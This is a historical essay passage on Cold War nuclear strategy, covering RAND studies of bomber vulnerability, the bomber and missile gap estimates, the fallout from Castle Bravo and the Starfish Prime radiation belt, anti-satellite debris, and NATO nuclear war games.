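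The planned system did worst of all. A medium-sized atomic bomb, delivered with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on most bases. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within a hundred miles of the sea, where radar gave little warning, and a small number of bombs could eliminate most of the aircraft that had reached them. Moving the bases back to a middle distance would hardly have helped, because it would only have reduced the number of trips Soviet bombers could make, and bombers carrying atomic bombs, unlike those carrying high explosive, need only one. Even the bases at home were in danger. If the Soviets committed 120 bombs to a mass attack and SAC had too little warning, it would lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers. With adequate warning, it would lose under 20 per cent.

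Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and sending them through overseas bases only to refuel. A bomber would spend two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory, at irregular times, so an attacker would probably hit an empty runway. Using tankers alone would cost 3.2 times as much, even before counting the bombers lost through repeated refuelling in the air. They also wanted SAC to treat getting its aircraft off the ground as a separate task from launching an attack, and to begin takeoffs automatically when radar picked up enough unidentified aircraft. They suggested setting the trigger low enough to produce two or three false alarms a year, which would also serve as practice.

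The analysts conceded that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviets would be able to do in 1956. If the Soviets had 30 bombs, fighting from improved bases close to the Soviet Union looked tolerable. If they had 120, it cost as much as the tanker system. The refuelling-base system cost about the same in either case, so the analysts could recommend it without knowing how many bombs the Soviets would have. The Air Force was already moving in this direction for some of its bombers when the report appeared.

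### An illustration

A simplified example, not one of RAND's calculations, shows how much bomber survival depends on the number of Soviet weapons. Suppose the United States spreads 1,600 bombers evenly over 30 bases, about 53 on each, and each attacking weapon has a 0.6 probability of destroying the aircraft on its target base. Ten weapons aimed at ten different bases destroy on average 10 × 53.3 × 0.6 = 320 bombers and leave about 1,280. Thirty weapons, one per base, leave an average of 1,600 × 0.4 = 640. With ninety weapons, three per base, the aircraft on a base survive only if all three weapons fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so about 102 bombers remain on average.

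The table repeats the calculation for larger attacks and for three changes the United States might make.

| Average number of bombers surviving | 10 weapons | 30 weapons | 90 weapons | 180 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 bombers on 30 bases | 1,280 | 640 | 102 | 7 |
| 3,200 bombers on 30 bases | 2,560 | 1,280 | 205 | 13 |
| 1,600 bombers on 60 bases | 1,440 | 1,120 | 448 | 102 |
| 1,600 bombers on 30 bases, 70 per cent of which take off in time | 1,504 | 1,312 | 1,151 | 1,122 |

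If the attacker has ninety weapons, buying another 1,600 bombers adds only about 100 survivors. Doubling the number of bases saves more, but if the attacker also doubles its weapons, the number of survivors falls back to 102. Wohlstetter and colleagues objected to relying on dispersal for this reason, because a bomb costs much less than a base. Getting aircraft off the ground is the only one of these changes that still works as the attack grows, because extra bombs on an empty base destroy no bombers. However, the 70 per cent is an assumption about warning, and a clever attacker would try to reduce it.

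### From bases to a theory of deterrence

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) describes Soviet attacks on Strategic Air Command (SAC) bomber bases, which RAND analysts designed by mapping routes, altitudes, winds and radar coverage to find gaps. In one attack set in 1956, 56 Soviet heavy bombers cross into the United States singly, mostly at night, about two for each of SAC's 29 bomber bases. SAC loses 86 per cent of its bombers. In another, 148 bombers destroy about 95 per cent of the aircraft. If SAC has four hours' warning of that attack, most of its aircraft escape, but at most 12 per cent are ready to fight. The rest land at other airfields without what they need, and a second Soviet wave is heading for those airfields.

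RAND also looked ahead to 1961, when it expected the Soviets to have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which travel between continents in about half an hour. It calculated that 250 ICBMs could damage about 70 per cent of SAC's bombers and tankers even if fewer than half of the missiles worked.

RAND's analysts had assumed that SAC's forces outmatched the Soviets' in numbers and quality before the attack, yet found that what survived would be almost powerless. RAND concluded that a large, unprotected force was a poor deterrent and could even be dangerous to its owner. If the Soviets could win, but only by striking first, they would have a strong reason to do so: "We would invite his attack." RAND recommended some fifty measures, including better radar to the south, shelters for aircraft, and alarms that would report a nuclear explosion at any base to all the others. They would cost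 about 5 per cent of what the government already planned to spend on SAC and its defence. RAND added that none of this meant a Soviet attack was coming, which depended on Soviet intentions.

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", a January 1959 *Foreign Affairs* article that grew out of a talk to the Council on Foreign Relations. The article breaks retaliation into six hurdles. A force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The fractions that get over each hurdle multiply, so if, for example, 70 per cent of a force got over each of the last five, only about 17 per cent would destroy its targets (0.7 to the fifth power).

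Wohlstetter applied this reasoning to an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that attacking a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be madness even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that each bomber was at a separate base in a very strong shelter, and estimated its chance of surviving an attack at about one in a million. The enemy could fire a thousand missiles at each shelter. If each missile had only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying the shelter, the shelter's chance of surviving all of them would be 0.986 to the power of 1,000, or slightly less than one in a million.

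Wohlstetter also complained that many Western writers assumed a helpful enemy, who would send a huge fleet of bombers over the Arctic straight through the American radar lines. He called these assumptions "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". Some government war games had the same fault. RAND had pointed out that they fixed the amount of warning in advance instead of letting the Soviet side try to reduce it, and that the results were then taken as reassurance.

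This reasoning has held up better than almost anything else from the period. But Wohlstetter also wrote that deterrence might fail at "critical junctures in the 1960's", and that claim depended on how many missiles the Soviets would soon have.

### The bomber gap

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* uses declassified CIA documents to recount how the estimates went wrong. It also reprints an internal CIA essay by the analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that is harsher on everyone involved.

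According to Kaplan, the first scare began on 13 July 1955, when American attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers flying past at an air show. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that many. To estimate future production, they used the floor space of the Bison factory, which they knew from German wartime photographs, and American aircraft makers' rule for how fast production speeds up with practice. They also assumed that the factory worked two shifts and that the Soviets would soon build a second factory. By 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate predicted that within four or five years the Soviets would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

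Edward Proctor's economic analysts at the CIA used the planes' tail numbers to reach a different answer. They found Bisons with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The production dates left no time to build the missing planes. The analysts concluded that the factory was making planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, and that the Soviets were building about half as many as the estimate required. The Air Force objected, with some reason, that the sample was small and that the CIA was drawing conclusions from the absence of sightings. Some analysts later wondered whether the same bombers had flown past the attachés twice, but nobody ever confirmed it.

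The argument was still going on when the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the estimators switched from forecasting bombers to forecasting missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. That figure had always rested partly on a belief about Soviet aims. American studies showed that an attacker would need about 500 bombers to destroy the main targets in the United States, and analysts thought the Soviets wanted to destroy them. Proctor's analysts had disproved a bomber count, but hardly anyone, even among the CIA's sceptics, questioned the belief about Soviet aims.

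### The missile gap

The estimate of late 1957 projected that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. The first evidence against it was that the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs by the summer of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, said that in the company's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. He concluded that the CIA must be missing some Soviet tests, and Senator Stuart Symington took his case to the director of the CIA and then to the President. There were no missing tests, and Lanphier's sources had probably been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

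Eisenhower stayed calm about the missile gap partly because he had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster found that the old estimates had assumed a second factory, which the Soviets never built, and production rates that turned out to be wrong. Eisenhower therefore had reason to distrust the missile forecast, which the same people had made using the same methods, even without knowing how many missiles the Soviets had.

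In 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that their programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. The next estimate, which the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, placed the danger later but was still badly wrong. The first column of figures below shows the number of launchers that later analysis established, as reported by Parkinson and Potter.

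| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Actual | Agreed estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In the illustration above, 1,472 of the 1,600 bombers survive an attack with four weapons, about 25 survive 140, and about four survive 200. The illustration is unfair to the estimators because it leaves out Soviet bombers, but it also overstates the damage the missiles would do by assuming that all of them would arrive.

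Finding this out took longer than it might have. The U-2 had photographed the main Soviet test site in August 1957, but its flights never covered most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles, and Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months because he feared the diplomatic consequences. Flights over the Soviet Union ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Gary Powers on his way to photograph two suspected missile sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya.

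In August 1960 a secret Corona satellite returned usable film, after thirteen earlier attempts without a full success. The film covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp, but coverage mattered more, because analysts could rule out missile sites only by seeing every place they could be. As more film came back, suspected missile sites turned out to be something else or to be at an early stage of construction.

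Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had begun passing documents to the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was exaggerating a force that barely existed. One agent's word could not settle the matter, but it was consistent with the pictures. Analysts also gradually worked out that a disaster at the Soviet test site in October 1960 had been the explosion of a new type of missile. This suggested that the Soviets might be waiting for a better missile than the one analysts had been counting.

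In June 1961 the agreed US estimate of Soviet missiles for the middle of that year fell to between 50 and 100. On 21 September it fell again, to between 10 and 25, which ended the missile gap but was still at least two and a half times the actual number.

### Why the estimates were wrong

Bird and Bird blame effective Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, false Soviet announcements, and real Soviet success in testing missiles. The testing success deserves more weight than it usually gets. The first Soviet ICBM worked, and the Soviets kept testing it. Analysts inferred that they meant to deploy it widely, which Parkinson and Potter call a mistake based on "the strongest evidence available". The missile was enormous, needed huge supporting facilities, and used fuel that could not be left in the tank for long. Because it made a poor weapon, though it launched satellites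 well, the Soviets decided to deploy very few and wait for its successors, a decision that none of the American agencies knew about.

In February 1959 Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. In June, Proctor and a colleague accepted the claim as fact in an internal paper.

The charge of bias falls mainly on the Air Force, which stood to gain more bombers and missiles from higher estimates of the Soviet threat. SAC's intelligence staff briefed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, which photographs of empty fields could not disprove. But the Air Force was not the only source of bias. Bird and Bird spent their careers at the CIA, which published their account, and their narrative is more favorable to the Agency than the table is. The agreed estimate for mid-1961, which Proctor had largely drafted,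 ran up to 200, higher than the Air Force's own figure.

The Army and Navy made the most accurate forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. In 1960 they expected only about 50 missiles by the following summer, and in June 1961 they said "a few". Hardly anyone had listened, because both services were competing with the Air Force for money and the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had even tested an atomic bomb. The two services may have been right for bad reasons. An outsider judging by motives and track records would have had good grounds to discount the most accurate forecast available.

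Secrecy also kept the national estimates from the people doing the calculations. After 1958 RAND no longer received them and saw only the Air Force's figures, or SAC's, which were higher still. Its strategists followed good practice and tested their conclusions by assuming fewer Soviet missiles than the Air Force did. The conclusions held with 150 or 250 missiles in place of 500. But the strategists did not know that some agencies were predicting 50, and nobody suggested they try four. Such a test protects only against errors within the range the analyst thinks to try.

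Kaplan uses this against Wohlstetter, who had tried to separate his article from the missile gap by insisting that comparing totals was irrelevant. The criticism is fair about the timing. Without the inflated estimates, there was little reason to think that deterrence was about to fail around 1961. On Wohlstetter's own reasoning, the Soviet Union had more to fear from a surprise attack that year, since it had four missiles that took a long time to prepare. The criticism is much weaker against his main argument. The case for the refuelling-base system did not depend on the estimate, and spending 5 per cent to protect a force is reasonable insurance even if the enemy turns out to be weak.

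### Why the build-up went on

The new count undercut Khrushchev's threats during the 1961 Berlin crisis, and Bird and Bird credit it with giving the government a sounder basis for choosing weapons in 1962 and 1963. But the United States kept building missiles, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles.

Part of the explanation is momentum. Sputnik had led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by the time the photographs came in, those programmes had factories and supporters in Congress. The second-strike argument also supported building new weapons whatever the Soviets had, since Minuteman and Polaris were much harder to destroy than bombers parked in rows. The argument was easy to stretch, and a magazine for supporters of the Air Force cited Wohlstetter in arguing that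 deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal", because the force had to absorb the first blow. The calculation did not establish how large a force was enough, and RAND had expressly declined to say whether the country needed more bombers.

The Air Force adopted the parts of RAND's programme that suited it. Its commanders dispersed their aircraft and put some on patrol in the air, which wore them out faster and helped justify replacements. They resisted shelters, saying these might cost $10 billion or more, although RAND had estimated about $1.75 billion over six years for the whole group of measures that included shelters. Kaplan thinks they really objected because sheltered bombers would have weakened the case for dispersal and patrols.

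There was also a respectable reason to keep building, since the 1961 missile count did not show how large the Soviet force would become. Even the September estimate forecast only that the force would not grow markedly in the months ahead. Penkovsky had warned that the Soviets would eventually have a great many missiles, because the whole economy was at the service of the programme. Analysts could see new launch sites under construction, but they could not tell from photographs how many more there would be in five years.

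The agencies had already fought over this in 1960. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap because estimates were now based on what the Soviets were likely to do, and no longer on the most they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing that followed, demanded to know why the basis had changed. His concern was reasonable, because photographs can't correct a mistaken judgment about intentions, and leaders can change their minds faster than anyone can build a silo. Estimating what the Soviets could do, however, had produced the estimate of 500 missiles. Gates's method was the better one for 1961, but it would have been a poor guide to the years that followed. In the mid-1960s American analysts underestimated the Soviet build-up, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

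## Physical tests: fallout, radiation belts and orbital debris

RAND could estimate how many parked bombers a Soviet attack would destroy because scientists knew from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and a series of tests how far blast and heat reach. Doctrine in the early 1950s dealt almost entirely with those two effects. Scientists also knew that nuclear explosions left radioactive material behind, but they had measured it mostly after small explosions, and planners gave it little weight until a very large test went wrong.

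### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, seven weeks after Dulles announced massive retaliation, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The government has not declassified the full explanation, but physicists generally blame the lithium in the fuel. The designers had treated one form of lithium as nearly inert, but it produced extra fuel during the explosion.

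The mistake about fallout mattered more for doctrine. When a fireball touches the ground, it draws up earth, and the heavier particles fall within hours, while they are still intensely radioactive. An explosion high in the air lifts little earth, and most of its radioactivity decays before the tiny particles land. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 took place high in the air, so it did far less radiological harm than Bravo.

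Dust from Bravo fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away, and the Americans took two days to evacuate the people there and on nearby Uterik. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, 14 miles outside the official danger area. The navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. The 23 crewmen received about 290 roentgens, when the limit for American atomic workers was 3.9, and one died that September. The test became public knowledge only because the boat returned to port.

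Some scientists had seen the danger. Official guidance since 1945 had suggested that fallout was insignificant, according to the dissertation *Nuisance to nemesis*, while a secret Atomic Energy Commission study warned that in a war it would harm the attacker's population as well as the victim's. But there was very little data. The only ground-level American explosion with a properly mapped fallout pattern had been a 1.2-kiloton shot in Nevada, according to *Radioactive Fall-Out Hazards from Surface Bursts of Very High Yield Nuclear Weapons* (Borg, Gates and colleagues, 1954), a military staff study finished two months after Bravo. Bravo was 12,500 times larger than the Nevada shot. A 10-megaton test in 1952 had produced only upwind and crosswind readings, because there was only ocean downwind. Bravo's dust landed on islands, where survey teams could measure it.

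One study found that a 15-megaton ground burst would give anyone in the open a dose of 500 roentgens, enough to kill most people, over a strip about 180 miles long and 40 miles wide. Up to 90 per cent of the lethal area, or more, could lie beyond the reach of blast and heat. The study therefore reclassified fallout from a bonus effect of ground bursts to a primary one.

The same study worked out how people could protect themselves from fallout. Its radiation weakens roughly in inverse proportion to time raised to the power of 1.2, so seven hours after the explosion it is a tenth of what it was after one hour, and after two days it is a hundredth. Someone 150 miles downwind would have about eight hours to get out of the way, but would need to know where the dust was heading, which nobody could forecast without wind measurements up to about 100,000 feet. Borg and colleagues recommended sheltering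 at once, ideally under three feet of earth, and leaving after a week or ten days.

In *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, the Commission's chairman, Strauss (1955), estimated that survival might have depended on shelter or evacuation across an area of 7,000 square miles. The accompanying report conceded that without full-scale tests the country would have been "in ignorance of the extent of the effects of radioactive fallout". Strauss said the dust fell where it did because the wind had changed unexpectedly. A 2013 government study rejects this and attributes the heavy local fallout to the volcano-like character of the explosion. The Americans had sound measurements of the fallout within months, but the official explanation stood for nearly sixty years.

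### Civil defence and allies

The measurements reached civil defence planners slowly. In early 1955, Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration, complained to Strauss in letters now in a Commission file that the data had existed for nearly a year and the government had "done nothing to advise the American people" (McCool and Peterson, 1955). Cities and states had no official figures to plan with. Strauss published his figures the same month.

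American civil defence at first treated nuclear attack as a worse version of ordinary bombing. In 1953 it favoured evacuating cities by car, but traffic was already a problem, and fallout added the danger that evacuees might drive into it. By the late 1950s planners had turned to fallout shelters and largely given up on protecting people close to an explosion, according to the National Park Service's *Civil Defense Through Eisenhower*. Eisenhower accepted the physics of fallout, but whether shelters were worth building was a separate judgement, and he refused to pay for them. Estimates ran from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and he feared that a country organised around shelters would become a garrison state. In 1958 his administration ruled out a large federal programme and instead advised householders on building their own shelters.

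In Britain the same evidence led to bleaker conclusions. *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall, 2026) describes a secret report from March 1955, in which a group led by the civil servant William Strath considered the effects of ten 10-megaton bombs falling on British cities without warning. The group estimated that 12 million people would die and 4 million would be seriously injured, together nearly a third of the population. It also found that almost nowhere in so small a country would be free of the risk of contamination. In June a minister told Parliament that home defence plans were being completely overhauled because of fallout (Hansard, 1955). NATO's civil emergency planners had assumed until the end of 1954 that a war would be conventional, and received new assumptions in January 1955.

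Fallout also complicated any plan to use nuclear weapons near friendly troops. By Borg and colleagues' figures, even a 1-megaton ground burst would leave a lethal strip about 52 miles long and 12 wide, and West Germany was only about 140 miles across at its narrowest. High-altitude winds over Europe usually blow from the west and would have carried much of the fallout towards the Soviet side, but a commander could not count on the wind on a given day. Exploding bombs in the air avoids most of the problem, but cratering a runway or breaking open a bunker takes a ground burst, and the Soviets would decide how high their own bombs exploded.

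The strategy hardly changed. A NATO strategy paper from about the end of 1954 still called for an early atomic counter-attack on Soviet bombers and their bases, on the grounds that Europe could be defended only by destroying them at source. Fallout arguably strengthened the case for this, because each bomber that got through would now do more harm.

### Starfish Prime

In 1958 the United States exploded three bombs of one to two kilotons above the South Atlantic to test whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons they released. The field did trap them, but weakly and briefly. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, roughly a thousand times more powerful, 400 kilometres above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific.

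The debris of a nuclear explosion emits electrons as it decays. Earth's magnetic field makes them spiral and bounce between the northern and southern hemispheres while they drift around the planet, so a cloud of electrons over the Pacific becomes a belt around the Earth within hours. A satellite that crosses the belt receives a dose of radiation on every pass, which degrades its solar cells and electronics.

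About seven satellites failed over the following months, roughly a third of those in low orbit. They included Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, which the United States had launched in April, and Telstar, a commercial communications satellite that reached orbit only after the explosion. Soviet high-altitude tests that October added to the radiation. The Air Force had a satellite designed and built in sixty days to measure the belt, and its measurements showed the radiation fading much more slowly than expected.

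Before Starfish Prime, as before Bravo, physicists knew that the effect existed and had tested it with a small bomb. They had little basis for judging how large it would be or how long it would last at yields a thousand or ten thousand times greater.

### Program 437 and the two treaties

In the early 1960s nobody could reliably steer a missile into a satellite, but a nuclear warhead could destroy one from miles away. The United States built two nuclear anti-satellite weapons. Program 505 used a modified anti-missile interceptor, and Program 437 used a Thor missile based on Johnston Island.

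Starfish Prime exposed the flaw in both. The radiation would damage the attacker's satellites along with the enemy's, and the United States depended on its satellites to count Soviet missiles. It therefore made sense to use the weapon only in a general nuclear war, when satellites might no longer matter, or against a target, such as a Soviet bomb in orbit, that was dangerous enough to justify losing some American satellites.

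Defense Secretary Robert McNamara still approved Program 437 in November 1962, four months after Starfish Prime, and it became operational in May 1964. Dickey attributes its decline to competition for money, gaps in radar coverage and an inflexible targeting system. The program formally continued until 1975. Starfish Prime made the weapon much less useful, but it was not the recorded reason for dropping it.

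The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Bravo test started the pressure for it. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea that month, arguing that the United States was ahead and that Moscow might cheat. *Nuisance to nemesis* finds that fallout in wheat and milk finally decided the matter in the White House. Damage to satellites was at most a supporting argument. Because of the treaty, nobody has repeated Starfish Prime, so forecasts of what a nuclear explosion would do to modern satellites rest on calculation and a handful of tests from 1958 to 1962.

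The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not ban missiles like Program 437's, which would have gone straight up from the ground. The treaty is less closely linked to the tests. Dickey presents it as the end of a decade of diplomacy to protect reconnaissance satellites, which was the aim of the sanctuary school. The superpowers also gave up little by agreeing to it, because bombing from orbit offered them few advantages.

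### Debris

Better guidance later let missiles destroy satellites by collision, which avoids the radiation but leaves wreckage. The counts below are approximate and include only pieces that ground radars can track, generally those at least about ten centimetres across.

| Test | Altitude | Tracked pieces | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | Last piece fell in 2004 |
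| China, 2007 | 865 km | 3,500 | Most still in orbit |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | 175 | Gone in under two years |
| India, 2019 | 285 km | 130 | Gone in about three years |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | 1,800 | Most gone within about three years |

China's anti-satellite test destroyed one of its own old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C. Russia's test destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite, and the debris forced the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

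Orbital debris undermines the control school's comparison of orbit with the sea, because the fragments of a destroyed satellite keep moving at about 7.5 kilometres per second. They differ slightly in speed, so they spread along the old orbit within days. Over the following months their orbits drift apart until they form a shell around the Earth, where they cross the orbits of other satellites at around 10 kilometres per second. At that speed a 1.4-gram aluminium ball one centimetre wide has about the energy of a one-tonne car moving at 25 miles an hour. Only drag from the thin upper air removes the fragments. This takes months at 250 kilometres but can take decades or centuries above 800, and any collision in the meantime makes more fragments.

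Debris from an attack on a satellite threatens each country in proportion to the number of satellites it has nearby. As a rough calculation, suppose an attack leaves 150,000 fragments wider than a centimetre, about what NASA estimated for the Chinese test, in a shell between 700 and 1,000 kilometres up. The shell has a volume of about 200 billion cubic kilometres, so a satellite with a cross-section of ten square metres, meeting fragments at 10 kilometres per second, would have about a 0.24 per cent chance of being hit each year. A country with ten satellites there could expect one hit in about forty years, and a country with a thousand could expect two or three a year. Real fragments spread over a wider band, which lowers both rates but not the ratio between them. The risk of debris gives the United States a strong reason for restraint and China a growing one, but it gives North Korea hardly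 any.

Governments have learned part of the lesson. China has continued to test interceptors but has not destroyed another satellite. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface to their target. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same, with China and Russia against and India abstaining. The pledge covers only testing, so a country can still keep such missiles and use them in war. The United States had already shown in 2008 that its own worked. Attackers can also jam satellites or hack their ground equipment, as Russia did on the day it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

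Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408 fourteen years after the Chinese test had shown how much debris such a strike creates, and while its own cosmonauts were in a nearby orbit. The debris figures and the danger to a country's own crew therefore did not reliably predict restraint.

### A nuclear weapon in orbit, and interceptors

Since February 2024, American officials have warned that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon to place in orbit. Russia denies this. In April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. An American executive order of December 2025 called for a plan to detect and counter such weapons.

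In *Resilience from Above*, Garretson (2026) expects one nuclear explosion to disable nearly every satellite in low orbit, within a week in one passage and within a month in another. He writes that collisions could begin within days and that radiation could disable replacement satellites for about a year and a half. Garretson, a retired Air Force officer, is arguing for factories on the Moon that could rebuild the satellites, so he has reason to stress the worst case. But Starfish Prime showed that radiation from a nuclear explosion can disable satellites, and more than ten thousand are now working, compared with a couple of dozen then. His proposal has a precedent in Project Horizon, the Army's planned Moon base.

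The United States is also planning Golden Dome, a missile defence that is to include interceptors in orbit. The plan revives the high-ground school's hope that weapons in space could stop ballistic missiles. Like von Braun's space station, an interceptor cannot stay above its target. If each one can reach a rising missile anywhere within 600 kilometres of the point beneath it, it covers about one part in 450 of the Earth's surface. On average, 450 interceptors must therefore be in orbit to keep one in position, and 4,500 to meet ten missiles launched together. The number is lower if the orbits are well chosen and higher if some interceptors fail. Supporters can reasonably reply that launches are far cheaper than in the 1980s and that companies already operate thousands of satellites. But an opponent can still respond by launching more missiles from one place, and the interceptors would be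 flying where a nuclear explosion does the most damage.

Garretson suggests that Golden Dome could stop an orbital bomb during launch or in orbit. He also notes that it may be hard to confirm that a satellite carries one. If Russia deploys such a weapon, Russian and American leaders will be working from much the same physics. Russia's leaders could conclude that the bomb is useless because it would knock out their own satellites too, or that it is a good threat because Russia has only a few hundred satellites to lose, while the United States has many thousands.

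## War games and survey experiments

Planners could use measurements of fallout and radiation to work out what a nuclear weapon would do to a town or a satellite, but not what a government would do after the first one exploded. Brodie had assumed that any nuclear war would be unrestrained, while Kissinger had assumed that both sides might keep to limits, and no physical test could settle which was right. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a study of games about nuclear weapons with specially tailored effects, opens with the British defence official Michael Quinlan's remark that there was "no empirical data beyond 1945" on the question. The nearest substitute for such data is to watch what people decide in an imaginary crisis.

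### How a war game differs from an experiment

In a war game, people play governments or commanders in an invented conflict. The designers write the opening scenario and rules in advance. In a free-play game, the players may do anything their forces allow, and umpires, often called the control team, decide what happens as a result. An exercise adds real forces, so that pilots fly or hackers break into working computers.

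A game of this sort usually runs once, with one set of players. If it ends in disaster, nobody can tell whether other players would have avoided it. Experimenters deal with this by running the same situation many times and changing one thing. They assign people to versions at random, so that any large difference in results probably comes from that change, and they normally keep a control group. In a survey experiment, the cheapest kind, each respondent reads one version of a story and chooses a response. Some researchers now run war games this way too, with dozens or hundreds of teams. This gives them a comparison group. The major drawback is that senior officials such as the Secretary of Defense might play once but won't play the many times an experiment needs.

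### Carte Blanche

From 20 to 27 June 1955, NATO held its largest air exercise yet, Carte Blanche. One allied tactical air force, together with Strategic Air Command, fought another, according to the Canadian records in *1 Air Division*. The Bundeswehr's *History of defence planning* reports that more than 3,000 aircraft flew 12,347 sorties and that referees judged the effects of imaginary nuclear strikes.

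Someone leaked the results to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Of the 335 simulated weapons, 268 exploded in West Germany, according to Isegoria's *Tactical nuclear war, Wykeham-Barnes concluded, favored the aggressor* (2025). Officials put the simulated German toll at 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded, figures also reported in The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War Would Be Hell*. The usual accounts add that this estimate left out deaths from fallout, even though the exercise took place fifteen months after the Bravo test.

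The casualty figures were calculated from a list of targets that the pilots and commanders supplied. Anyone with that list could have done the calculation without launching an aircraft. The targets were concentrated in West Germany partly because both of the opposing air forces were NATO's and had many of their bases there. In a real war, more of the bombs would have fallen further east, but Soviet commanders would have had strong reasons to hit the same West German airfields. The design therefore probably exaggerated West Germany's share of the bombs without exaggerating the danger it faced.

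NATO governments had hoped that battlefield nuclear weapons would make up for divisions they did not want to pay for. The savings ignored the damage to the country being defended. West Germany had joined the alliance the month before, and polls there showed growing opposition to nuclear weapons. Peter Wykeham-Barnes, a British air force officer, concluded that tactical nuclear war favoured the aggressor, which also undermined the policy. Wohlstetter's group at RAND had reached a similar view about parked bombers by calculation.

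Military plans changed much more slowly than public opinion. After another NATO exercise four years later, Canada's delegation reported that the use of atomic weapons was "more or less taken for granted by commands", according to the University of Toronto's *Exercise Sidestep, 1959*. NATO formally adopted flexible response only in 1967, and it still kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. The earlier exercise had shown how destructive using them would be, but NATO lacked the extra divisions it would have needed to do without them.

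### Proud Prophet

Carte Blanche began with nuclear war already under way. A separate question was whether a government could use a few nuclear weapons and then stop, and one American game left officials hopeful that it could. In that game, SCYLLA III-73, the American side fired 54 nuclear weapons in Iran to halt a Soviet invasion. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes a January 1974 memo expressing optimism that limited nuclear use could send a signal and prevent a wider war.

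The 1983 game Proud Prophet went very differently. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run games at RAND, proposed it to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis, and directed the control team. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a War Room article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, gives the fullest account among these sources. Several hundred people played around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the American decisions through stand-ins, so that their involvement would not change how the others played or become known to the Soviets.

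The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, which NATO took four days to trace. The Soviet Union and its allies then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When their armies began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind to stop reinforcements. The front stabilised, but both sides went on to use larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. They then used strategic weapons against military targets such as the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk, and these strikes also damaged cities. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline throughout, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered the massive strike that NATO doctrine set out as its last stage, and the umpires put the death toll at half a billion.

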